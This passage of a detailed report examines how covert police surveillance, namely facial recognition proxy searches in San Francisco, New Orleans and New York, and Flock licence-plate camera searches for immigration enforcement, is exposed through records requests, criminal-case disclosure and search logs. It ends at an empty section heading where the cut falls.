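In 2021, Secure Justice received documents that confirmed the outsourced searches in San Francisco, according to its legal complaint, which 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) quotes. The exposure lag was therefore about a year, but most residents had no way of knowing about the searches until the Post's story in May 2024.

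These searches also cast doubt on the police's statement to EFF that they could not find a single email discussing face recognition in the year and a half after the ban took effect. The police's own report says officers were asking for face searches in 2020, and KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reported that officers' emails revealed the practice. Unless all those emails fell outside the period or the terms of EFF's request, the police missed some of them.

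Secure Justice sued the city in July 2024. It alleges that the police left several proxy searches out of their annual reports and failed to submit use policies for 42 surveillance tools. The suit also covers other departments, including the Human Services Agency for its monitoring of social media. Secure Justice wants an audit of the past five years and a court order against further use of facial recognition.

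More than two years later, the case has produced no reported ruling or settlement. The Voice of San Francisco described it as ongoing in autumn 2025. In summer 2026, the group's director, Brian Hofer, said in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* that the group was still litigating.

In July 2026 the city's Board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance, despite objections that it changed reporting requirements, including some on surveillance, according to Mission Local (2026). If future annual reports contain less information, outsiders will lose the kind of document that disclosed the five searches.

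### New Orleans and Project NOLA

In 2020 New Orleans banned police from using facial recognition, and in 2022 it replaced the ban with a narrower rule. Police could then use the technology to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general "surveillance tool". For each search, they had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two examiners had to agree on a match. They also had to report these searches to the city council.

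From early 2023, officers also used a much faster system run by Project NOLA, a non-profit headed by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. The group had installed facial recognition in more than 200 of its street cameras. When a camera spotted someone on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) exposed the arrangement in May 2025. At least four of the people arrested with the system's help faced only nonviolent charges.

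The official reports made facial recognition seem of little use to the police. According to Biometric Update's summary, one report recorded 13 uses and no arrests between October 2022 and July 2023. But Project NOLA claims that its cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests from early 2023, and the police included none of these cases in their reports to the council.

Lagarde was fairly open about the cameras and posted some of the arrests on Facebook, but how officers worked with him was hidden. In one case, a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA used facial recognition to suggest a name, then put the man on its watch list, and a few days later an alert led police to him. Police wrote in their report that Lagarde had helped identify the suspect but did not mention the facial recognition.

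Jason Williams, the district attorney, saw nothing unlawful in acting on Lagarde's tips and compared them to a call from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison is fair for unsolicited tips, but not for the phone case, in which the detective approached Lagarde and supplied the pictures.

The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, confirmed that officers had received the alerts and said she had paused them in April. She also began a formal review of how many officers had used them and whether they had broken the law. But a department spokesman said the police did not "rely on" or "condone" the system.

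After the story, a council member proposed Ordinance 35,137, which would have authorised the police to keep using the live system. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, argued that the council should restore the 2020 ban because the police had not followed even modest limits. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported that the proposal had stalled by December 2025. The council did not restore the ban either, so the 2022 rule stayed in place.

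### Delay and cost

| City | Earliest known use | First exposure | From records request to publication | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2019 | By November 2025, through records released under a court order | Five years and two months | To obtain the records; Amnesty won in 2022 |
| Austin | May 2022 | May 2024, through the press | Not reported | None needed to obtain the records |
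| San Francisco | 2020 | 2021, through documents that Secure Justice received | No request reported for the documents that exposed the searches | To enforce the ban; pending since July 2024 |
| New Orleans | Early 2023 | May 2025, through the press | About three months | None needed to obtain the records |

The New Orleans request took three months and the New York request more than five years, but the New York request was harder. The Post's reporters could combine police emails with court records, interviews and Facebook posts, so they could publish without getting everything they had requested. Amnesty wanted internal records from the country's largest police department and had few other ways to learn what they contained.

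Filing a request costs little, but contesting a refusal is expensive. Amnesty had Quinn Emanuel, a leading litigation firm, working on its case alongside S.T.O.P. A local resident who got the same refusal might well have given up. New York courts must award legal fees to a requester who substantially wins if the agency had no reasonable basis for its refusal, but the requester has to find a lawyer long before then.

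In September 2025 Matt Dorsey, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a bill to end the fee awards for plaintiffs who win under the city's surveillance ordinance. Dorsey said the awards encouraged baseless suits, which had already cost taxpayers "hundreds of thousands" of dollars, and that Hofer stood to gain from a law he had helped write. EFF replied that residents usually can't enforce the ordinance without a lawyer, and that officials are often reluctant to report their colleagues.

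Dorsey is right that the city pays for its own defence even when it wins, as it did when EFF and the ACLU sued over police use of a business district's cameras in 2020. But a plaintiff with a baseless case gets no fees, so fee awards give people little reason to bring one. Ending the awards would mostly deter people with good cases and little money.

### Whether a pending request changes behaviour

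Some people who file FOI requests hope that the request itself will make an agency stop. That seems to have happened in New Orleans. The Post began asking for records about the alerts in February 2025. On 8 April, before the story came out in May, Kirkpatrick told Lagarde to turn the alerts off until she was sure they were lawful.

Kirkpatrick gave a different reason for the pause, saying a captain had identified the alerts as a possible problem during a review. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial...* linked the pause to the newspaper's questions. Both explanations may be true, since a records request could have prompted the captain to start checking.

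The timing suggests that the first request had some influence on the pause. The alerts ran for a little over two years, and the request came only about three months before publication. If the pause had been equally likely at any time, it would have had roughly a one in nine chance of falling in those three months. But an attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025 had killed 14 people and led to an outside report on the New Orleans police, which could also have prompted a review. Kirkpatrick's email gave another motive, the fear of losing cases against violent criminals because officers had broken the rules. Someone could request the captain's emails from February and March, which might settle the question.

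San Francisco is a counterexample. EFF appears to have filed its request around the end of 2020, yet officers asked for more face searches in 2021. The officers may never have heard of the request, which would have gone to the department's records staff.

Even in New Orleans, the pause was only partial. The app stopped alerting city officers, but Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. That May, Kirkpatrick said the department had used the technology to identify an escaped prisoner.

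Later records requests showed that officers were still asking Project NOLA for help. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages from the police, including emails from November 2025 in which officers sent Lagarde photos of suspects to find. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers, but the department dismissed them, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. That argument would be much weaker in San Francisco, where the ban also covers information obtained from the technology.

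Stanley thought it reasonable to presume that the practice was continuing in April 2026. By then Wollenweber had received no police records dated after November.

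## Disclosure in criminal cases

A person on trial has a stronger claim to police records than someone who files an FOI request. The prosecution must hand over certain evidence without waiting for a request, and a judge can dismiss the case if it doesn't. Defendants also have strong reason to ask how the police found them. But they usually learn about a search from police reports, and the police can leave it out.

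### What prosecutors must hand over

In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence any evidence that favours the accused and could affect the verdict or sentence. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court made clear that this includes evidence known only to the police.

Whether a face search falls under this duty is disputed. Police usually call a match an investigative lead, and a prosecutor who doesn't plan to show it to the jury may see no reason to disclose it. But the software usually returns several candidates, and one of the others may be the culprit.

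Courts have disagreed about how much the defence may see. In Florida, police arrested Willie Lynch for selling drugs after a facial recognition search produced his name, and he asked for the photos of the other possible matches. A state appeals court ruled against him in 2018 because he could not show that those people looked like him, which he could hardly do without seeing the photos. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery suspect, information about the software that had matched his face, including its error rates.

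Some states require more disclosure than the Constitution does. Since 2020, New York prosecutors have had to disclose nearly everything in the police file automatically and by set deadlines. They normally don't count as ready for trial until they certify that they have done so.

### Finding a search that the file leaves out

Suppose the detective with the shop camera's picture wrote only that she had identified the thief "through investigative means". The defendant's lawyer can see from the file that nobody knew his name on Monday afternoon and the police had it by Tuesday. The lawyer asks the prosecutor where the name came from. If the answer is vague, the lawyer files a motion asking the judge to order the police to produce any search requests, lists of candidates and emails. At a pretrial hearing, the lawyer can also cross-examine the detective about when she first heard the name and from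 whom. She would then have to disclose the search or risk committing perjury.

Vague wording can be a clue. Wisconsin's public defenders train their lawyers to treat the phrase "investigative lead" as a sign of possible facial recognition, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported in September 2026.

Computer records can also contradict a detective's report. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness complaint. The detective first reported that the department's Facial Identification Section had found no match, then a few hours later reported a possible match from the same section. The case management system showed that the match had come from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). Williams was the wrong man. He is 6 feet 2 inches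 tall and says in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that police were looking for someone eight inches shorter.

### Parallel construction

In parallel construction, police find a second way to obtain evidence and leave the first out of the case file. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts, and telling agents not to mention them in reports or testimony. An agent might learn that a certain truck was carrying drugs, then ask local police to find a traffic violation and stop it, and the file would begin with the traffic stop.

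Officials defended this as a legal way to protect sources. It can protect an informant's life, and a second route to the evidence may be lawful. But a defendant can't ask a judge to examine the first route without knowing it exists.

Police can easily hide a face search behind a victim's identification. The detective gets a name from the software, puts the man's photo among five others and shows them to the victim. If the victim picks him, the report can say that the victim identified the suspect, without mentioning the search. The identification is not really independent of the search, because the victim saw the photo only after the software chose it. Since the software looks for similar faces, it may well have chosen an innocent man who resembles the culprit. Officers in New Orleans also left Project NOLA's face alerts out of their arrest reports.

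San Francisco's 2020 gun case, which led to EFF's complaint about police records, shows how hard it can be to tell whether police really identified a suspect independently of a face search. The regional intelligence centre ran a face search on a man in a police bulletin, who was suspected of firing a gun, and got a possible match. The San Francisco Chronicle exposed the search just over a year after the city's ban took effect. The police said that they had not asked for the search and had identified the man independently.

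If so, the ban's exception for unrequested matches probably applied. A defence lawyer could test the claim by checking whether the first record of an officer naming the man predates the centre's message. An officer who recognised him only after reading the message may have been influenced by it. No penalty for the department has been reported.

### The search for Zuhdi Ahmed

The fullest account of a proxy search in a criminal case comes from Judge Valentina Morales's ruling in *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, a New York City criminal court case published by FindLaw. On 20 April 2024, pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli protesters clashed at Columbia University. Police wanted to identify a red-haired young man accused of throwing an object at someone. Their own facial recognition software found no match, so they posted his picture on Instagram.

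Police policy allowed officers to compare a suspect's face only with arrest and parole photos, unless a senior official approved a broader search in a specific case.

On 3 June a fire marshal emailed a detective to say he had run the Instagram picture "through our facial". The Fire Department had access to Clearview, which had matched the picture to photos from a 2022 high school graduation. The marshal did not yet have the young man's name, but offered to get his driving licence photo if the detective could find the name. The marshal replied "Bingo" when the detective sent Ahmed's name, date of birth and licence number about two hours after the first email.

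The police could not have obtained the licence photo themselves without a warrant or subpoena. They digitally changed the length of Ahmed's neck in the photo and placed it in a set, from which the complainant picked him. On 13 June prosecutors charged Ahmed with a felony and a misdemeanour, and in September they dropped the felony.

Prosecutors had 35 days to make their first disclosures, or 65 with an extension, but took 126. Ahmed's lawyers, from the Legal Aid Society, noticed signs in those papers that the Fire Department had been involved. Prosecutors questioned the detective, who had had the emails all along, only after the lawyers raised this. They obtained the emails on 22 and 28 October, so the exposure lag was about four and a half months. The emails, written by the participants, confirmed the search.

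It remains unclear who had the idea. Prosecutors said the marshal acted on his own after seeing the picture, but they gave two versions of where he saw it. Morales pointed out that the marshal later told the detective not to hesitate "to reach out again", which suggests that the police may have asked for help the first time.

### What the judge decided

Morales held that prosecutors had to disclose records of the fire marshal's work automatically. New York fire marshals are legally police officers, and this one had used his official powers to investigate the crime, so she held that the records were legally in the prosecution's possession. She disagreed with prosecutors, who had treated the Fire Department as an outside body whose records they could only subpoena.

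The Fire Department produced a single seven-page Clearview report with 24 matching photos almost five months after the judge signed a subpoena. The marshal's screenshots showed that the software returned hundreds of results, but nothing explained how he chose Ahmed.

On 17 June 2025 Morales dismissed the case because prosecutors had run out of time. They had certified in November 2024 that their disclosures were complete, but she found they had not made reasonable efforts to get the missing material. That made the certificate invalid, so they had never been ready for trial. By her count they had used 187 days, four more than the law allowed.

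The face search was only one reason the certificate failed. Prosecutors had also not disclosed data about the altered photo, and had turned over police disciplinary records and the complainant's medical records late. Morales held that each of these failures was enough by itself to invalidate the certificate, so Ahmed would probably have won even if prosecutors had handed over every Fire Department record on time.

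She found that the steps described in the emails "clearly contravene" the police department's rules and that the detective had tacitly approved those steps. But she did not dismiss the case for that reason or rule on whether to exclude the identification. The Legal Aid Society (2025) described the dismissal as resting on "speedy trial and due process grounds", but the order grants only the speedy-trial motion. The order is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other judges.

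### The suit and the call for an investigation

Legal Aid asked the Fire Department in November 2024 for its Clearview contract and its policies on facial recognition. The department acknowledged the request and twice set itself a deadline, but released nothing and ignored several appeals. Legal Aid sued in July 2025, asking the court to order a diligent search and the release of the records within 60 days. No ruling has been reported.

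The department has been more open with the press. It told the news site The City that approved fire marshals have access to Clearview, according to extracts from the article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA pro-Palestinian protester arrested due to facial recognition tool* (2025). So the marshal did not need a secret account, and the search was covert because neither he nor the detective told the prosecutors or the defence about it.

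In August 2025 Legal Aid also asked the inspector general for the police to investigate both Ahmed's case and the Special Activities Unit's searches. Legal Aid did not know which photos the unit was searching or whether anyone had approved the searches, so the unit may have broken the policy or may just have been better at finding matches among the permitted photos.

It is unclear whether the inspector general took up the request. The New York City Department of Investigation's *OIG-NYPD Issues Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) lists five investigations open at the end of 2025, but it includes only those that had been open for at least six months. All five must therefore have begun before Legal Aid's letter, and the list would omit any investigation the letter prompted. In early December 2026, The Chief reported that a watchdog report had brought new scrutiny to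 the NYPD's use of facial recognition.

The police have changed the rule that the detective sidestepped. In the version Legal Aid cited, any one of three senior officials could approve a search outside the arrest and parole photos. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the policy in force since February, links the three titles with "and", which, read literally, requires all three to approve. This makes an official exception harder to get, which could make detectives more tempted to seek an unofficial favour from another department.

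A New York City Council bill addresses such favours directly. It would require the Fire Department and five other agencies to publish policies on their surveillance tools, and would bar the police from using those agencies' data in ways that violate police policy. Gale Brewer introduced the bill in February 2026, and it went to committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 690* (2026).

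### Dismissal, exclusion and notice

Dismissal gives prosecutors a strong reason to question detectives early, but it can also let a guilty person go free because of an officer's omission. The victim loses the case too, while the officer may face no penalty. There has been no report of discipline against the marshal or the detective in Ahmed's case.

A judge can instead exclude evidence from an improper search. Federal courts generally do this when a search violates the Constitution, but not when it breaks only an agency's own rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed recordings that a tax agent had made without the approval his agency's regulations required. A defendant would face the same difficulty if police identified him by breaking their department's own ban on facial recognition. A city ordinance might not help him much more, unless the ordinance or state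 law provides for excluding the evidence.

Defendants have a better chance of getting evidence excluded if police misled a judge. In early 2025 an Ohio judge excluded evidence in the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, whom police had identified with Clearview's facial recognition software. Police had not told the judge who approved their search warrant that the software's results also included other people, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. Cyber Daily's *US judge throws out Clearview AI facial recognition evidence in murder case* expected the ruling to stand because Clearview says its results are not admissible in court. That is a weak reason, since judges can approve warrants based on information that would be inadmissible at trial. The omission of the other names is a more serious problem.

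People can also sue after a wrongful arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective go ahead. The judge held that police may not arrest someone solely on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque in question. The ruling encourages police to check a face recognition match, but a detective who checks it can still conceal where the name came from.

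Washington state requires agencies to tell defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them, and Maryland has required similar disclosure since 2024. Under these notice laws, the defence doesn't have to prove that the match was favourable, or even suspect that there was one. The laws still rely on the detective to tell the prosecutor. New York's police department already has a policy of giving prosecutors any case-related results, but such a policy works only if officers record their searches, including those that someone else ran for them.

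### How often defendants are told

No one has a national figure for how often police tell defendants about facial recognition. Garvie (2023) estimated that police had used it in "tens if not hundreds of thousands of cases". The few counts of disclosure are local. The Washington Post found that in Miami, 1 in 16 people arrested after a facial recognition search learned of the search. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, has had a face search system since 2001, and by 2016 police were running about 8,000 searches a month. That year, the county's public defender told Georgetown University researchers that prosecutors had never disclosed a search to the public defender's office as *Brady* evidence.

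Milwaukee's figures are vaguer but more recent. In April 2025 its police acknowledged that they had used other agencies' facial recognition licences for two to three years without a written policy. The chief did not issue a ban until February 2026, so the earlier searches did not violate one. But cases that began with those searches were still going through the courts in September. The ACLU of Wisconsin read the reports in more than a dozen cases that the police had identified as involving facial recognition, and found that many did not mention it, even though the police knew about the search in each case.

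Milwaukee's district attorney, Kent Lovern, says that his office gives the defence whatever it receives about facial recognition. In a 2021 home invasion case, prosecutors handed over all five candidates that the software had suggested. But Lovern's chief deputy acknowledged that police sometimes don't share the details of early leads with prosecutors until they have corroborated them. That may leave out candidates whom police looked at and dropped, who could matter most to the defence.

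### Searches that no trial will reveal

When a search leads to no charge, there is no defendant to ask about it. San Francisco's five later proxy searches produced no matches, so a criminal case could not have exposed them. If police identify a protester but decide not to arrest them, they normally won't tell the protester about the search. The searches revealed in court are therefore a skewed sample that leaves out most failed searches and much surveillance of people who have done nothing illegal.

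Guilty pleas remove most of the rest. About 95% of criminal convictions in the United States come from pleas, many entered before the defence has examined the evidence closely. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to disclose material for challenging witnesses before a plea. A defendant who is offered a short sentence, or release that day, also has little reason to spend months finding out how the police identified them. If Ahmed had accepted a deal in his first four months, the emails would probably have stayed in the detective's inbox.

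Intelligence agencies seldom have to explain themselves to a defendant, because most intelligence work never leads to a prosecution. If the NSA used Mythos to break into foreign computer systems, as the Financial Times reported, nobody would be on trial to demand the records. When intelligence does lead to a prosecution, the government can ask the judge to let it replace classified documents with a summary. Federal law also clearly requires prosecutors to tell defendants about evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance, but for about five years the Justice Department told no defendant about evidence from a major warrantless programme. It began doing so in October 2013, after its lawyers had assured the Supreme Court that defendants would get such notice.

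## Search logs of shared police systems

The system that runs a search logs it, even if the search leads to no arrest. Outsiders rarely see such logs, but since 2025 they have obtained many from customers of Flock Safety. Flock's network has more than 120,000 licence-plate cameras, according to Watford (2026). Its software uses AI to read each passing plate and describe the vehicle, including details such as a roof rack or a broken window. Police can search their own cameras and those of any agency that shares with them.

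The relevant restrictions are mostly state limits on sharing camera data, not bans on the cameras. Federal immigration agencies have searched the data anyway, either directly or by asking local police to run searches.

### What one entry holds

Flock gives each agency two logs. The organisation log lists searches by the agency's own staff, and the network log lists other agencies' searches of its cameras. H.C. van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects released logs. van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, published an entry with these details:

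| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Officer's name | Redacted |
| Agency | Houston TX PD |
| Networks searched | 5,888 |
| Period searched | 27 September to 4 October 2024 |
| Licence plate | Redacted |
| Reason | INV |
| Case number | Blank |
| Time of search | 4 October 2024, 05:00:47 UTC |

A log entry records what the officer asked for, but not what the cameras found or who received the results.

Houston's search covered 5,888 networks, each belonging to a different Flock customer, and each customer's network log should contain a record of it. A town with a few cameras therefore holds records of searches from all over the country. On 23 May 2025, for example, someone at the sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, ran two searches and gave "ICE" as the reason. The sheriff's log shows that the searches covered 89 networks but does not list them. Researchers found records of the same searches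 in the logs of at least ten other agencies.

### Danville's log

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used one city's log to show that police had run searches for ICE, which had no contract with Flock. Anonymous researchers had requested the log, covering June 2024 to May 2025, from police in Danville, Illinois. Officers from across the country had typed reasons such as "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is ICE's deportation branch).

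The reporters also asked police departments about the searches. They counted more than 4,000 lookups by local and state police that were run for federal agencies or had a potential immigration focus. Some lookups mentioning ICE predate President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, so they went unexposed for at least four months.

Since 2023, Illinois has barred camera operators from sharing plate data for immigration or abortion enforcement. But many of the officers who ran the 4,000 lookups worked in states where helping ICE is legal, and some searches may have concerned ordinary crimes. The lookups are therefore leads for investigating possible breaches and don't prove that any occurred.

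Lookout Santa Cruz reported that police elsewhere in California had searched Santa Cruz's cameras more than 3,700 times between June 2024 and August 2025 using terms related to immigration and customs enforcement. Nearly three quarters of these searches gave the reason "HSI", for Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that investigates crimes such as child exploitation and drug trafficking. HSI has reportedly moved most of its investigators to deportation work since January 2025, so the label is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a search concerned immigration.

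### Three routes into Washington state's cameras

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, is the most careful study of these logs. The Center requested records from 48 agencies in Washington state and received them from 35. It compared the logs with each agency's list of sharing partners and found three ways for federal agencies to get data.

At least eight agencies had agreed to share their cameras with the Border Patrol (a "front door"). The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it (a "back door"). Proxy searches, such as the ones in Yakima County, are a "side door".

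The relevant state law, Keep Washington Working, bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. The researchers thought the Yakima County searches "almost certainly" broke it, though they did not report a court ruling on them. The back-door searches are harder to judge because some Border Patrol agents gave "immigration" as their reason, while others wrote "narcotics trafficking" or just "investigation". It is also unclear whether the departments had unknowingly given the agents access by ticking a box for national sharing.

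The Border Patrol's searches ran from at least 9 May to 24 August 2025. That August, a Colorado news outlet first exposed the agency's unauthorised access to local cameras, and 404 Media found the same searches in logs from two Washington towns. The searches had therefore gone on for about three months before they were exposed.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, confirmed the federal access on 25 August. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged "limited pilots" with CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and with Homeland Security Investigations. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, and that Flock had paused them. He conceded that the company had "communicated poorly" and had not set up separate permissions for federal users.

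Flock Safety replied that the university's study contained "many inaccuracies" and that the company never shares customers' data "without their knowledge or permission". But in March 2026 Flock acknowledged that some California networks had been "inadvertently accessible" to agencies in other states, The Almanac (2026) reported.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois began its audit because one user was unusually frank in a search log. On 9 May 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched cameras across the country and typed "had an abortion, search for female". Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, ordered the audit in June. His staff examined a sample of 12 local agencies and found that CBP had access to Illinois data, according to the Wednesday Journal (2025).

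Giannoulias announced on 25 August that Flock had broken the 2023 law. Flock confirmed the same day that CBP had been running a pilot, but disputed that it had broken the law. A spokesperson told the Illinois Times that CBP may have used the data to investigate human trafficking or for another purpose besides civil immigration enforcement. Giannoulias did not say that CBP had sought immigration information. Because the law prohibits sharing for particular purposes, CBP's access suggests a breach but does not prove one.

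Adams (2025) noted in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law contains no specific penalties. Giannoulias told Flock to shut off CBP's access. The city of Evanston switched off its cameras and gave notice to end its contract, which Flock contested.

### San Francisco's two discoveries

In California, a breach is easier to prove from a log. Since 2016 a state law, SB 34, has prohibited California police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies for any reason, so an investigator who finds a search by a Texas police department in a California log does not need to know its purpose. A second law, SB 54, restricts help with immigration enforcement.

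The San Francisco Standard reported in July 2025 that San Francisco and Oakland police had shared data with federal agencies, including the FBI, since August 2024. In September it reported that San Francisco had also given out-of-state police direct access, which they had used to run 1.6 million searches. At least 19 of those searches were marked as related to ICE, according to EFF (2025). The federal sharing became public after 11 months and the direct access after about 13.

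Most of the searches in the 1.6 million figure probably came from officers who were searching every camera they could reach and had no interest in San Francisco. But SB 34 makes no exception for such searches, so the log is strong evidence of a breach, although no court appears to have ruled on it. The police reportedly said that outside agencies no longer had access. Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged in a February letter to its California customers that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities.

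San Francisco's police found another problem in May 2026, when a routine audit turned up 299 searches made over about a year for federal and out-of-state agencies. All of them came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a state-based body with permission to use the cameras. The centre had lent its access to analysts at the Western States Information Network, who ran the searches, according to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026).

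The searches were detectable because the analysts named the agencies they were helping. Mission Local (2026) saw a list that included the US Marshals, the Forest Service and the Idaho state police, with reasons for the searches ranging from homicide to poaching. If the analysts had typed only "homicide", the searches would have looked like lawful ones by a California agency. The network said the analysts had not known about the state's sharing ban.

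The police chief, Derrick Lew, confirmed the searches in June and cut off the intelligence centre. According to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026), Lew said the department could not tell which searches had produced a match: "therefore, we don't know what was actually disseminated". Two city bodies began investigations. Flock replied that its system had not failed and that its logs had enabled the police to find the problem. That was a fair point, though the searches had continued for about a year before anyone noticed.

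### New York's new ban

On 25 August 2026, S.T.O.P. (2026) and the civil rights group LatinoJustice PRLDEF published a report on New York police who had searched Flock for ICE. The two groups found searches explicitly for ICE by police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga. For some, police gave the reason as "Immigration (civil/administrative)", meaning the driver was not suspected of a crime.

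The groups also suspected the State Police, the State Intelligence Center and police in Lancaster of using generic labels to hide immigration searches. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on search patterns rather than stated reasons.

The report appeared on the day the state's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act began to prohibit formal and informal cooperation with ICE. The searches it describes came before the ban and so did not break it, but they are examples of what the attorney general's new Office of Immigrant Trust, which enforces the act, will have to look for. Officers who want to keep helping ICE now have a good reason to describe their searches more vaguely.

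### Vague reasons and hidden recipients

Many officers gave vague reasons for their searches. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) analysed a year of searches of one agency's licence plate cameras by police across California. In 13.1% of those searches, officers gave only "Investigation" as the reason. More specific reasons can also mislead, because "warrant" may mean a judge's order or an administrative warrant that ICE issues itself.

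The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. After police departments released logs that exposed open investigations, 404 Media obtained warnings for officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. Police legitimately worry that a detailed reason appearing in thousands of logs could warn a suspect, but a reason vague enough to prevent this is also useless to an auditor.

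Even when an officer gives an honest reason for a search, the log doesn't show where the results went. A California officer can search for a stolen car and then email its location to a federal agent, and the log will show an ordinary local search. The grand jury called this practice "side-sharing" and found that Flock had no direct way to detect it.

Agencies can also help ICE without running a search. Flock's cameras compare passing plates with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, and one of the FBI's lists, "Immigration Violator", contains only records that ICE enters. If a police department subscribes, its officers get an alert when one of those vehicles passes. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list although the department's transparency page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.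 EFF learned this by requesting settings, because the subscription would not have appeared in a search log.

### Settings that contradict the log

An agency that checks only its settings can miss searches that appear in its log. In Renton, Washington, the police department's sharing list contained no out-of-state or federal organisations, yet its log showed searches by the Border Patrol. The list also named 91 organisations whose cameras Renton could search, but its officers' searches had reached as many as 6,511 networks.

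In May 2026, reporters asked Kristina Bell, the police chief in Redwood City, California, about suspicious searches. Bell replied that the city had seen no evidence of unauthorised access by law enforcement agencies, but her department had been checking its own settings rather than the search logs. When staff then went through 10,192,450 log records dating back to April 2023, they found 99 unauthorised searches.

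Redwood City's police said 96 of these searches occurred because Flock had misclassified outside agencies as Californian. Flock employees had run the other three as demonstrations, without permission. Bell disclosed the searches publicly in August. Flock considered it highly unlikely that the searches had returned any of the city's images, but Bell said the department could not verify this independently.

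The discrepancy was much larger in Mountain View. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reported that Flock had enabled a statewide search setting without the Mountain View police department's knowledge. More than 250 Californian agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. A separate nationwide setting had given federal agencies access, including the Air Force. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the city council voted unanimously three weeks later to end the contract.

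### What Flock changed

Flock has changed its sharing rules and its logs since these searches came to light. The grand jury, van Pelt, Flock's letter and Langley's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) describe the main changes.

| Date | Change | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2025 | Flock ends national lookup for Californian agencies and blocks new sharing with other states | Direct access becomes harder, which leaves proxy searches |
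| July 2025 | Flock blocks searches in California that contain certain immigration or reproductive-health terms | An officer can try again with a different word |
| August 2025 | Flock labels federal users and removes them from state and national lookups | Federal searches become easier to spot |
| December 2025 | Officers must choose an offence from a list; network logs lose officers' names, plates and free-text reasons | Reasons are easier to count but harder to check |
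| April 2026 | Flock introduces Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | Administrators get warnings, but outsiders don't |
| By the end of 2026 | Flock will require case codes and Audit Assistance, and suspend users who search abnormally | Auditors can compare a search with a case file |

The December 2025 change to Flock's network logs did the most damage to outside research. The company told customers that it was removing details from the logs to protect investigations and officers. In June, Langley had promised that Flock would preserve every search and its reason "permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose camera was included".

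Flock had a serious reason for doing this. Several departments had released unredacted logs, which van Pelt's website used to build a searchable database of more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. A suspect could use it to learn that police were looking for them. But this risk is a much stronger reason to hide plates from the public than to hide an officer's name from another police department whose cameras the officer searched.

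The network log still lists the agency that ran each search, so an auditor in California could spot searches by a Texas police department. Yakima County's searches would be harder to find because the word "ICE" was entered as free text, and under the new format it would not appear in the ten neighbouring agencies' copies.

Audit Assistance looks for activity that departs from an agency's usual pattern, so it may overlook an agency that routinely runs searches for ICE. Langley credits it with helping to catch officers who abused the system. Marlow, the ACLU lawyer, objects that nobody knows what share of violators it catches, and that it could be 95% or 5%. Flock has not had an independent evaluator measure that share.

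### Refusals, and neighbours who have copies

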